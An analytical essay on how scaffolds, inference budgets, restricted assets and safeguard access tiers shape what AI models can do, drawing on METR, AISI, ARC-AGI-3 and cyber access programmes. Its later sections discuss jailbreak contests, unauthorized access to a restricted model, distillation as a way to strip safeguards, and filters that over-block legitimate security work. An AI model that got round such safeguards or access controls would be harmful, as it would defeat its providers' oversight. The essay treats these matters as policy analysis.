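The best evidence against large gains from commercial scaffolds comes from METR, which measures a model's time horizon, roughly the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. METR had been using the ReAct and Triframe scaffolds, and sceptics thought commercial ones would do much better. When METR tested this with Opus 4.5, Claude Code and ReAct did about equally well, with Claude Code ahead in 50.7% of resampled versions of the results. With GPT-5, Codex was ahead of Triframe in only 14.5%.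 Neither difference was statistically significant, and giving Claude Code four times the token budget barely changed its result.

METR's test has limits. It used GPT-5 rather than the version OpenAI had tuned for Codex, and nobody checked in on the work, although both products are designed for a person to do so. Codex runs repeatedly ended with an offer of further help when there was no user to respond.

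These findings can be reconciled because METR compared scaffolds that all worked reasonably well, while many of the biggest gaps elsewhere come from a scaffold that suits the model or task badly. A bad scaffold can halve a model's score, but once a model has a decent one, further engineering may add little on many tasks. There are exceptions, such as Gundlach and colleagues' finding that Claude models did exceptionally well with Claude Code on CORE-Bench, which tests whether an agent can reproduce the results of scientific papers.

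### GPT-6.2 Astra and its memory

ARC-AGI-3 shows how much one part of a scaffold can matter. Its scores depend on how many levels a model completes and how few actions it needs compared with people.

| Model | Standard setup | Setup adapted to OpenAI's models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, July 2026 | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 62.7% for $26,098 | 99.9% for $18,817 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, November 2026 | 70.3% for $24,200 | 100% for $4,100 |

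The first row comes from OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) and covers only the public games, so it can't be compared directly with the others. ARC Prize ran the GPT-6 tests itself, on games it does not publish. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026) quotes ARC Prize's announcement of both GPT-6.2 scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists the 100% under 17 November.

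The adapted setup changes the model's memory but adds no hints or code sandbox. OpenAI's models produce private reasoning before they act. When OpenAI examined GPT-5.6 Sol's failures in July, it found that the official setup discarded this reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The setup also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with a summary. This roughly tripled the score and used a sixth as many output tokens.

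In ARC Prize's later tests, the standard setup lets the model carry forward the notes it writes, while the adapted setup keeps the reasoning itself. More reasoning did not make up for the missing memory. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard setup at its highest reasoning setting, compared with 96.7% on the adapted setup with reasoning effort set to "none".

Whether the extra 30 points for GPT-6.2 are a systems gain depends on the baseline. ARC Prize wanted one simple setup for every developer's models, and the gain is real when measured from there. But OpenAI trains its models with retained reasoning and summaries, and ChatGPT and Codex use both. For judging what customers get, 100% is therefore the ordinary score, and 70.3% is the score when the model lacks part of the software it normally runs with.

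Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports an even larger jump, with Claude Opus 5 scoring 99.95% in the Strands open-source scaffold, compared with 30.16% in the official results. This score deserves less weight than ARC Prize's own runs because a vendor is reporting on its own product and anyone can tune a scaffold on the public games.

### What restricted assets add

A scaffold can also connect a model to things that hardly anyone else has. In the notation used earlier, the asset gain is

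$$F(W,S,B,A,0,t)-F(W,S,B,0,0,t),$$

the tester's success rate with the restricted asset minus the rate without it.

Such an asset may be data, expertise or equipment. If the compression firm gives a model its unpublished source code and ten years of crash reports, the model can check what an outsider could only guess. Goemans and colleagues are more concerned with governments, which may have unpublished data on dangerous pathogens, expertise in nuclear physics, or a private cyber range (a simulated network for practising attacks). Classified instructions for making a weapon could supply the step that a model trained on public text is missing.

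Outsiders can measure only the second term of the formula. To measure the first, they would need the asset, and its holder has good reasons not to lend it or publish the results. The developer usually lacks access to the asset too. It could run tests jointly with a national security agency, but assets differ, so a result from one agency's data on software flaws is little help in predicting the result from another's data on pathogens.

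Public data gives only a rough idea of the size of asset gain. Goemans and colleagues, citing a survey by Davidson and colleagues, say that specialised datasets have given improvements equivalent to a thousandfold increase in training compute. The survey's summary table lists two gains of this size. One came from fine-tuning on carefully cleaned science text and taking the most common of many answers. The other came from training on human examples and preferences, which improved how well a model followed instructions. Neither needed a government's secrets, so the thousandfold figure is not an estimate of asset gain, though it shows that good data can greatly improve results on a narrow test.

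The secrecy also limits the problem because few people hold these assets. Unlike the gain from a scaffold, the gain from an asset doesn't spread to everyone unless somebody leaks or steals the asset.

### Does the base model still set the limit?

One objection is that tools only bring out what the weights already make possible. If so, governments and developers could keep focusing on the most capable models.

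Google's Big Sleep seems to support the objection. It connected a language model to a code browser and a debugger, a tool for examining a program as it runs. According to Goemans and colleagues, it was the first language-model agent to find a zero-day, a flaw unknown to the software's makers. It relied on a model at or near the frontier. Programmers had used debuggers for decades, and a debugger can't form a theory about where a flaw might be.

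But the model needed the debugger too, to check its theory against the running program. One success using both can't show whether the model or the scaffold set the limit. A better test is to keep the scaffold and change the model, then do the reverse.

*From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collects results of this kind on repairing software. With one scaffold, moving from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Opus 4 raised the score from 49.0% to 73.2%. Across scaffolds, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranged from 33.6% to 53.6%, so its best score was still almost 20 points below Opus 4's worst. This is good evidence for the objection, at least for these scaffolds. A better scaffold might narrow the gap, and testing existing ones can't rule that out.

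Goemans and colleagues reply that more people can now reach dangerous capabilities, even if the best models still determine the highest level of capability. Scaffolds cost little to build compared with training a model, and once someone publishes a design, anyone can copy it. Several groups outside the big developers have already built automated systems that look for software flaws. Secret scaffolds may not stay secret either. Gundlach and colleagues note that Claude Code's scaffold leaked by accident in March.

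The objection is about the hardest thing anyone can do with AI. This reply is correct, but it is about how many people can do somewhat easier things. The weights still matter most for an attack that only the strongest model can manage. But if a middling model can manage the attack with good tools, a free scaffold may increase the number of capable attackers from a few to thousands.

The reply is also much stronger for open-weight models. Goemans and colleagues mention a Chinese state-sponsored group that built a complex scaffold around Claude Code in the autumn of 2025. The group was well resourced, but it depended on a hosted model, and Anthropic could cut off its access. No provider can do that to someone who runs a good scaffold on downloaded weights.

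### Which gains last

Some of what a scaffold adds disappears as models improve, because developers train the same behaviour into the weights. In 2023, telling a model to think step by step improved its results on many benchmarks as much as increasing its training compute more than ninefold would have. Developers now train models to reason before they answer, so the instruction probably adds very little.

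Robotics may be going the same way. According to Understanding Robots, GPT-6 Astra can set the exact positions of a robot's gripper itself, without a specialised model to carry out its plan, and it briefly led a ranking of robot-control models. But it has to stop for several seconds at a time to think, and it is far too large to run on board a robot, so a small, fast model is still useful even where the large one has learned the skill.

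It is unclear whether scaffolds generally matter less for better models. In the software-repair results, the spread between scaffolds shrank from 20 points for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 4.4 for Opus 4 and 4.5. But the newer figure combines two models, covers fewer scaffolds, and comes from higher scores, which left less room for differences. Starace had predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but found that the strongest Anthropic model gained the most on the harder questions. Wang and Huang cite a study of ten models in which more capable models gained less on bug repairs and more on open-ended programming. That makes some sense, because bug repairs are short and have a clear end, while open-ended work gives a strong model more chances to use its tools.

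Training can also make a model more dependent on its scaffold. OpenAI's models learned to work with retained reasoning and do badly without it. Gundlach and colleagues speculate that Anthropic could gain in a similar way by training Claude inside Claude Code and adjusting the two together. An outside company that builds scaffolds couldn't easily copy this, and a new model might even do worse in its product than the old one.

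The gains most likely to last come from things that training can't put into the weights. A model can learn to plan, to check its work and, as Astra did, to write its own tools, which would reduce what the scaffold has to provide. But it still needs a computer to run those tools, access to release notes published after its training, and permission to open the compression firm's private files.

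## What more running time adds

Tools are of little use to a model that has to stop after a few thousand tokens. To find the flaw in the compression program, a model might have to read dozens of source files, build the program and feed it hundreds of damaged archives. The model processes the whole prompt again after each tool call, so an agent that takes 100 steps with a 100,000-token prompt processes 10 million tokens, even if it writes only 100,000 of them.

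### Four ways to spend it

The simplest way to use more inference compute is to let the model reason for longer before it answers. Each new token can build on the steps already written, so the model can correct earlier mistakes. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* lists five settings for reasoning effort, from "low" to "max".

A customer can also run the same task many times in parallel. The attempts differ because services usually choose tokens partly at random, so a test program, another copy of the model or a vote must then select an answer. In repeated submission, the model submits an answer, gets a response and tries again within a single run, with its earlier attempts still in the prompt.

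The fourth way is compaction, which means summarising older text, as Codex also does. It lets a model with a 200,000-token context window use 50 million tokens on one task, though the model loses whatever the summary leaves out.

### Why a check matters

Suppose a model has a 5% chance of producing an archive that crashes the compression program, and that each attempt is independent of the others. If $p$ is the chance per attempt and $k$ the number of attempts, the chance that at least one works is

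$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

With 50 attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds is 92%. The firm gets the full benefit because it can run all 50 archives through the program and see which ones crash it. If it had no way to check, picking one at random would give it a 5% chance, the same as a single attempt. Choosing the most common answer would help only if the right answer came up more often than any particular wrong one.

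Many checks are imperfect. If a check passes every right answer but also passes a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones, the first answer to pass is right with probability

$$\frac{p}{p+(1-p)f}.$$

An answer that passes the check has an 84% chance of being right if the check passes 1% of wrong answers, but only a 51% chance if it passes 5%. More attempts make it more likely that some answer will pass, but they don't make a passing answer more likely to be right.

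Real attempts also aren't independent. A model might have a 10% chance of success on half of all tasks and no chance on the rest. Its average success rate would still be 5%, but 50 attempts at each task would solve just under half of them, and 5,000 attempts would solve hardly any more.

### Ord's exchange rate

Toby Ord, a researcher at the University of Oxford, proposed a way to compare inference with training in Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025). His rule of thumb counts both in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten:

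$$\text{effective orders} = \text{training orders} + 0.7 \times \text{inference orders}.$$

Ten times more inference is worth about five times more training, since $10^{0.7} \approx 5$. The exponent 0.7 is a middle value from earlier studies, one of them on board games, which found that ten times more inference was worth between three and ten times more training.

Ord's example is a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations that then gets 10,000 times the usual inference. Those four orders of magnitude of inference count as 2.8 orders of magnitude of training, so the model should perform like one trained with $10^{24 + 2.8} = 10^{26.8}$ operations, or about $6 \times 10^{26}$, which Ord rounds up to $10^{27}$. Although its actual training compute is a tenth of the EU's threshold, its effective training compute is over 60 times the threshold.

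The result depends heavily on the exchange rate between inference and training. It is about $10^{26}$ if ten times more inference is worth three times more training, and a hundred times higher, $10^{28}$, if it is worth ten times more training.

Ord also warns that many methods plateau at a level that no amount of extra inference can raise, and that getting past it takes substantial research. A model like GPT-4 might be unable to use most of a 100,000-fold increase in inference. In a later version of the argument, *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* (2025), Ord writes that gains often level off after a few orders of magnitude, which is about the size of the increase in his own example.

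Ord cites OpenAI's o3 as evidence that developers are pushing the plateaus back. It used 10,000 times as much compute on a reasoning test as the smaller o1-mini, but these are different models, so some of the improvement came from training. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* reports that models that reason before answering had a compute-equivalent gain of 10 on three science and maths benchmarks. That is one order of magnitude, compared with 2.8 orders of magnitude in Ord's example, though the models were early ones.

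### The AI Security Institute's tests

Since then, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has measured the gains directly. In June 2026, *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al.) reported how up to 12 models performed on seven benchmarks as their token budgets grew.

The main experiment used five benchmarks and six models: Anthropic's Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6, and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4. For the other two benchmarks, which covered hacking, the results were ones AISI had already collected from ten models on one and five on the other. Every model in the main experiment ran in the same simple ReAct scaffold, which compacted the conversation at 130,000 tokens. A model could submit up to 999 answers to a task, but the run ended early if it kept submitting the same one. After each answer, the model received feedback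 on whether it was right in half the runs, and only confirmation that the system had saved it in the rest.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Average gain beyond usual budget | Where the curves flatten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 0.9 to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | All six models still improving at the limit |
| SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software) | 0.5 to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | No clear pattern |
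| FrontierMath (advanced maths) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | The two oldest models flatten first |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | Most models flatten between the usual budget and the limit |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | All six models flatten within the usual budget |

McFadyen and colleagues counted a curve as flat if performance rose by less than one percentage point for each tenfold increase in tokens. By that standard, all ten models were still improving on the narrower hacking benchmark at 50 million tokens. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied greatly between models.

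AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this work, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks between 1 and 10 million tokens. This is compatible with the tiny gains in the table because those start from the top of the usual range. Testers who already allow 7 or 16 million tokens have seen most of the improvement, which those who stop at 1 million miss.

On HealthBench, by contrast, performance plateaued at a very small budget. AISI's explanation is that more compute helps when a model can check its own work, for example by running code, and does little when feedback is weak. This fits the probability example. But the models had no tools on HealthBench, and another model graded their answers, so the test itself may also explain part of the plateau.

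Correctness feedback made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam. Repeated submission raised scores there by 25.2 points when the model was told whether it was right, and by 9.3 points when it wasn't. The lower figure is more relevant to most users, because someone who already knew whether an answer was right would seldom need to ask the model. Even that figure overstates the benefit, because a run counted as a success if any of its answers was right, whether or not the model could have identified the right one. When McFadyen and colleagues scored only the first or last answer, results fell on most benchmarks. They fell most on HealthBench, because models often reached a good answer and then made it worse.

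McFadyen and colleagues also compared one long run with ten shorter ones with the same total budget. Splitting the budget added between 3 and 6 points on the software and maths benchmarks, 19 on Humanity's Last Exam and 28 on HealthBench, again counting a task as solved if any run succeeded. The HealthBench figure may be too high, because the grading was noisy and the best of ten scores is often one that the grader set too high. They argue that the grading errors cancel out because they go in both directions, but the errors don't cancel when only the best score counts.

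Newer models solved a larger share of tasks than older ones on all six benchmarks that McFadyen and colleagues analysed task by task. On all but HealthBench, they also succeeded more consistently on the tasks they could solve. There was clear evidence that they used fewer tokens on only four of the six. Newer models also gained less from splitting the budget across several runs. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 all did worse with ten short runs than with one long one, presumably because they could make good use of the extra length.

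Despite the average progress, AISI reports that newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the benchmark.

### Longer tasks need more tokens

Hacking shows the value of long runs most clearly. In March 2026, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* reported tests that AISI had run alongside Irregular, a company that also tests models' hacking skills. About 8% of AISI's tasks fell only when the budget rose from 10 to 50 million tokens. Success rates followed a rough logarithmic pattern,

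$$\text{success} \approx a + b \log_2 B,$$

where $B$ is the token budget and $b$ is the gain from each doubling. Going from 1 to 2 million tokens therefore adds about as much as going from 25 to 50 million, which costs 25 times more.

AISI's other hacking benchmark, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to finish it. No model finished it with a budget under 30 million tokens.

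To see whether human time predicts token use in general, AISI took the cheapest successful run on each of 78 hacking tasks and 211 of METR's software tasks. The number of tokens rose roughly as a power of the time a skilled person would need:

$$\text{tokens} \propto (\text{human time})^{\gamma}, \qquad \gamma \approx 0.7 \text{ to } 1.0.$$

A task that takes a person ten times longer therefore needs between five and ten times as many tokens. AISI also gives round numbers of thousands of tokens for a minute of human work, millions for an hour and billions for a week. These are only a rough guide, because they rise faster than the formula allows. Even with $\gamma = 1$, if a one-minute task needs 10,000 tokens, an hour-long task would need only 600,000. Individual tasks also vary widely around the trend.

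A fixed budget cuts off the longest tasks first. AISI estimates that the best models could succeed 80% of the time on hacking tasks of about 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens, and on tasks of about 14 hours with 50 million. The effect may be smaller for software work. METR found that quadrupling Claude Code's budget barely changed its result, and AISI cites METR's findings as a reason to doubt that the pattern holds everywhere.

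### What an attempt costs

An agent's bill depends heavily on caching. When the service has just processed most of a prompt, it can reuse that work and charges much less for those tokens. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives a price of $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache, a fortieth of the price of new input.

The table assumes that 94% of an agent's tokens come from the cache, 4% are new input and 2% are output. It leaves out a small surcharge for storing text in the cache. The prices of the two GPT-6 models come from OpenAI.

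| Model | Price per million tokens (cached, new, output) | 10 million tokens | 50 million tokens | 1 billion tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $0.20, $8, $40 | $13 | $65 | $1,308 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $1, $10, $50 | $23 | $117 | $2,340 |
| GPT-6 Sol | $0.20, $2, $10 | $5 | $23 | $468 |

These figures are in line with AISI's from March, when runs with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. Many runs finish before they reach the limit. Without caching, the Fable 5.2 run in the table would cost $432 instead of $65.

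An individual can easily afford one such run, but the cost per success matters more. Irregular defines this as the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. If a $65 run works 5% of the time, each success costs about $1,300. The compression firm or a determined criminal could pay that. But 50 runs on each of 1,000 programs would cost over $3 million, which probably limits that kind of search to companies, governments and very well-funded groups.

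AISI and Irregular found that as the budget per run grows, the cost per success first falls, because runs get long enough to finish the job, and then rises, because more money goes on runs that went wrong early. A sensible buyer would stop a run near the budget where cost per success is lowest and start again, but someone who needs one particular result may have reason to go well past that point.

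Customers can also pay more for speed. Fable 5.2's fast mode costs twice as much and runs up to 2.5 times faster. By contrast, Anthropic charged half price for Mythos 5.1 when customers sent work in batches.

Ord's *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?* uses one of METR's charts to estimate what models cost per hour of human work replaced. At the task length where each model was most economical, the estimates ranged from $0.40 for Grok 4 to $40 for o3, compared with $120 for a software engineer. But models became much more expensive near the limit of their abilities. On tasks that would take a person an hour and a half, o3 cost $350 an hour and still failed half the time. Ord suspects that the OpenAI figures are several times too high because METR used estimated prices.

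The models in that chart date from 2025 or earlier, and the comparison now looks better for AI, at least in hacking. At Fable 5.2's prices, the 30 million tokens that The Last Ones requires would cost about $39, or $2 for each hour an expert would need. If only one run in ten succeeded, each success would still cost about $20 per expert hour.

Ord observes that until recently, about a dollar a day bought everyone the same quality of AI assistance. His essay for Forethought quotes Andy Warhol's remark that no amount of money can buy a better Coke than the one the bum on the corner is drinking. Spending more on inference now buys a better answer, but only for tasks where performance still improves with more inference.

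### Will falling prices close the gap?

One could object that rich users' advantage is temporary. If the cost of a given result keeps falling, everyone will soon be able to do what only a rich user can do now.

For any particular task, this is probably right. *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, estimates that the cost of reaching a given level of capability falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year. At that rate, the $1,300 success would cost between $130 and $260 after a year, and between $13 and $52 after two. Other estimates vary a lot by benchmark. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites a study in which the cost of a correct answer fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one maths test and 3.2 a year on another.

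The cost of a result falls faster than the price of a token. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) finds that token prices for the cheapest class of models halve about every 1.1 years, while prices for flagship models show almost no steady decline because models that reason cost so much more. Much of the fall in the cost of a result comes from newer models that need fewer tokens. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini used about 43 million output tokens to solve 27% of FrontierMath. By December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million, at roughly a third of the cost.

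So better weights account for part of what looks like cheaper inference. With distillation, for example, a new model can reach an older one's answers with less computation. Running the new model for longer can still improve its results. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go by repeatedly training its network to predict the results of its own search through possible moves. After 40 days, the network alone had a rating of 3,055, about the level of a human professional. With search, the same network reached 5,185, far above any human player.

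Epoch AI gives some reasons why costs might fall more slowly in future. Very small models may never be good agents, however developers train them, and distilled models seem more brittle. Benchmarks may also overstate how capable such models are, in which case costs have fallen more slowly than they appear to have.

But even a rapid fall wouldn't necessarily bring users closer together. Suppose two people spend $M_1$ and $M_2$ on the same task at the same price per token. Under AISI's logarithmic pattern, the difference between their success rates is

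$$b \log_2\!\left(\frac{M_1}{M_2}\right).$$

A user who spends 100 times more than another stays about 6.6 doublings ahead in tokens used, whatever the price of tokens. When prices fall tenfold, both users improve by the same amount. The one who spends less starts to catch up only when the other reaches a plateau or runs out of tasks to solve.

The gap could even grow, because $b$ varies between models. In McFadyen and colleagues' data, newer models gained more from each tenfold increase in tokens on hacking, FrontierMath and TerminalBench. On Humanity's Last Exam, SWE-Bench Pro and HealthBench there was little or no such trend, so cheaper tokens are more likely to let ordinary users catch up on those three benchmarks.

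## Same weights, different users: safeguards and access tiers

Two people can get different results from the same weights because one spends more or because the provider allows one to do more. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 cost the same per token, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes them as "the same underlying model". Anyone can buy Fable, but Mythos is mainly for customers Anthropic has vetted for work in cybersecurity or biomedical research.

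Fable 5 and Mythos 5 have the same weights, so their weights-only capability is the same. Their system capability is also the same, given equal tools and running budgets, because it is defined with safeguards off. Their deployed capability differs, but only for some users. When Fable 5 launched in June 2026, more than 95% of sessions never triggered a switch to a weaker model, and Anthropic considered Fable's performance in those sessions effectively equal to that of Mythos 5. Someone who drafts contracts would gain nothing from Mythos. A penetration tester using Fable, whom clients pay to attack their systems and find weak points, would get the older Opus 4.8 for much of the job.

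What a customer can do with Mythos also depends on which safeguards are on. In June, Anthropic gave security partners Mythos 5 without its cyber safeguards, and planned to give some biologists a version with the cyber safeguards but not the biology ones. Since October, even the lowest of Anthropic's security tiers has included Mythos, but that tier still blocks many kinds of attack.

Help Net Security reports that, during training, Anthropic held back the 5.2 model's progress in some skills that could speed up AI development, such as improving the design of language models. This limit is in the weights, so it applies to all of these customers, whatever their access tier.

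### Structured access

Shevlane (2022) named this approach in *Structured Access*. Under structured access, a developer lets people use a model at arm's length, limits what they can do with it, and stops them from getting around the limits by changing or rebuilding it.

A trained model is both information and a tool. People can inspect and copy the file, and with the right computer they can also run it. Publishing the weights gives people both the information and the tool, while hosting the model lets them use the tool without the information they would need to make their own version.

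Shevlane concludes that publishing only part of the information rarely works for know-how, because users end up with either too little to use the technology at all or enough to use it for anything. Researchers at Microsoft had this problem with DialoGPT, a chatbot that often produced offensive text. They published the model without the last piece of code it needed to write anything, so it was unusable until users found a substitute online, which gave them the whole chatbot.

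Published information can't be taken back, and the people who receive it can pass it on. A hosted service, by contrast, can withdraw a feature that turns out to be dangerous, and it can make users log in.

Shevlane divides the controls into two groups. Use controls cover who may use the model and for what. They can be part of the software or the procedure for getting access. A developer who doesn't want a model to diagnose patients could remove medical text from its training data, or turn away customers who want it for diagnosis. The other controls protect the first group by preventing people from modifying or reproducing the model. Distillation is the obvious threat to reproduction controls, because a copy trained on a model's outputs can have its abilities without its safeguards. According to Help Net Security, Anthropic has reported that the techniques it uses in Fable 5.2 cut the data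 that distillers collected by 90% to 99%.

OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example. The company sorted uses into those it generally allowed, those it banned, such as spam, and those it judged case by case. GPT-2 doesn't count, in Shevlane's view, because OpenAI at first published only the smaller versions, which were less useful for misuse but also for everything else. Fable comes much closer to the ideal, since it loses very little outside the areas its filters cover.

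### Anthropic's three tiers

In October 2026, Anthropic merged two earlier schemes into one with three tiers. One of the earlier schemes, Project Glasswing, had given Mythos to organisations that secure critical software. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out the rules, and Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 5.5 under different tiers. The test, CyScenarioBench, has 10 challenges in planning and carrying out multi-stage cyber operations, and the model attempted each one five times per tier.

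| Tier | Work it is for | Who can apply | Maximum users | Target for a decision | Successes in 50 trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Code review, fixing known flaws, sorting security alerts | No application needed | None | None | 0 |
| Defense Access | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days | 4 |
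| Red Team Access | Authorised attacks on systems the customer may test | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks | 34 |
| Specialized Access | Authorised attacks on power grids, flight systems and other critical systems | Organisations | 25 | None | Not given |

Without a tier, the filters blocked all 50 trials at the first prompt. Under Defense Access, they blocked 46 at some point, and under Red Team Access they blocked none. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Opens Its Strongest AI Models To More Cyber Defenders* (2026) gives a success rate of 67.6% with no safeguards, which must come from a different number of trials because 67.6% of 50 is not a whole number. So system capability on this test was about 68%, and deployed capability was 0% without a tier, 8% under Defense Access and 68% under Red Team Access.

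This is probably the cleanest public measurement of how much capability safeguards remove, since the weights and the challenges stayed the same. The challenges are operations of the kind that Defense Access is supposed to stop, so the 46 blocked trials mostly show the tier working as intended. They don't measure how often it blocks a defender's legitimate work, which a customer would also want to know. The four successes could also all come from one challenge.

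The compression firm from the earlier example can use any of the generally available models to look for flaws in its own source code. To have Claude write a file that triggers a flaw, it might need Defense Access. It would apply with its legal name, address and registration number, and describe its security work. It would also promise to use multi-factor authentication and to replace its API keys (the passwords that programs use) at least every seven days. The person who applies must also pass an identity check much like OpenAI's.

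Red Team Access requires much more. A small testing firm without an established accreditation must show a business registration at least a year old, at least two testers with recognised certificates, and recent client work. It must also run background checks and use devices it controls. These rules exist partly because anyone who steals an approved customer's login also gets that customer's tier.

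Approval changes which requests the filters let through, but only for cybersecurity. Every tier keeps the biology filters and the ban on extortion, election interference and the mass destruction of data. Members normally have to let Anthropic keep their traffic to look for misuse. Some companies with confidential data are exempt. Help Net Security describes a trial with Stripe, Salesforce and others in which automated monitoring runs on records that stay in the customer's own storage.

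Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies. Some penalties are automatic. For example, if an organisation on the developer platform exceeds its limit of 75 or 25 users, all its workspaces lose their special access until it is back within the limit.

Customers can also get some of the benefit of Mythos without joining the programme by using Claude Security, which scans code for flaws and suggests fixes. It can run on Mythos 5.2 for any company with an enterprise plan. Similarly, programme members can apply to build defensive products for their own customers, as long as those customers can't direct the model or see its raw output. Anthropic doesn't yet accept applications for products that let users prompt the model freely. Shevlane pointed out in 2022 that narrow GPT-3 applications, such as a chatbot that only answers maths questions,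 are easier to keep safe than open-ended ones.

### OpenAI's version

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber scheme in February 2026 with automated identity checks, then added tiers for people willing to prove that they work in security, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Expands Cybersecurity Program Before Deploying New Models*. Companies fill in a form about who they are and how they intend to use the models. OpenAI makes their answers part of the contract, so a customer who lies breaks the contract as well as a usage policy.

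OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) compares access levels using the same requests. One request was for a working demonstration of a published flaw in a popular web framework. With ordinary access, OpenAI's service either flagged the conversation or offered safer help, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions. With trusted access, GPT-5.5 wrote the demonstration and a vulnerable test server to run it on. It declined a follow-up request to try the attack on a live website and offered to help check systems the user owned. GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI gave to a small group in a limited preview, built the attack and tried it on a local test server.

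OpenAI says it trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to be more permissive and did not intend a significant increase in capability. This version therefore differs in its weights, not only in its filters. A provider can switch off a filter for one customer, but removing trained refusals requires a second set of weights. Two sets of weights can therefore have about the same system capability but very different deployed capability, even without filters.

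The two companies' schemes are otherwise alike. Both have a cautious default, a middle level for defence and a narrow top level for authorised attacks, and both require stronger account security at the higher levels.

### Do tiers make anyone safer?

The case for tiers needs three premises:

1. The provider can tell trustworthy users from dangerous ones.
2. The safeguards keep each user within their tier.
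3. People who are shut out can't get something equally good elsewhere.

None of the three has to hold perfectly, since a scheme that stops most attackers is still useful. But a serious failure of any one would undermine the other two.

A handful of people in a private online forum gained unauthorized access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, on the same day Anthropic announced that a few companies could test it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). They then used it regularly, though not for cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reports that they got in partly because one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor. Anthropic said it was investigating a report of access through an outside vendor's systems.

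This is good evidence that a list of approved users doesn't keep everyone else out, but weaker evidence about vetting, because nobody had approved the group by mistake. The incident came before the October rules on devices, background checks and short-lived keys, some of which seem well suited to preventing a repeat. Vetting failures are harder to count, because an impostor who behaves well looks just like a legitimate customer.

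Vetting also wrongly excludes some applicants. Anthropic has said it expects to turn down some who are eligible. Other exclusions are deliberate, such as the rule that independent researchers can't get Red Team Access, however good their record. Certificates, client references and a business registration are reasonable signs of honesty, but they are also signs of an established firm, and a talented newcomer in their first year of business may have none of them.

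The second premise involves a tradeoff between strong and precise safeguards. Before releasing Fable 5, Anthropic wrote that it did not have safeguards robust enough to release Mythos-level cyber skills to everyone, and that it knew of no other developer that did. It added that making safeguards both strong and precise enough was a major challenge. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) notes that the public version came out less than three months after Anthropic judged existing safeguards insufficient for such a model.

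Anthropic achieved this partly by accepting less precision. It set the filters cautiously, so at launch most biology and chemistry requests went to Opus 4.8. The filters seemed strong. Outsiders spent over 1,000 hours in a paid contest without finding a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short test. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the classifier Anthropic added after the June export order blocks the technique behind the order in over 99% of cases.

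Safeguards can still fail, and Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to prevent universal jailbreaks completely. It aims to make them take so much time and resources that it notices an attacker before much harm is done. This is a more realistic version of the second premise, but it relies on monitoring as well as filters. It is also less reassuring where one successful jailbreak is enough to do serious damage.

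### The cost to legitimate users

Fable 5's filters acted in just under 5% of sessions. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one session in 10,000 is a real attack. The filters would then act in nearly 500 sessions for each attack, and even if they caught it, almost all the users they affected would be harmless. When attacks are rare, any broad filter will mostly affect harmless users, even if it acts in fewer than 5% of sessions.

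The filters also affect some users more than the average suggests, because a security professional may ask about exploits all day while most people never do. According to longform.social, Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security workers, told the magazine CSO that Fable 5 sent his routine work, including incident response and basic forensics, to Opus 4.8. This was one person's initial testing, but it suggests that the filters were responding to the subject of a request rather than the user's intent.

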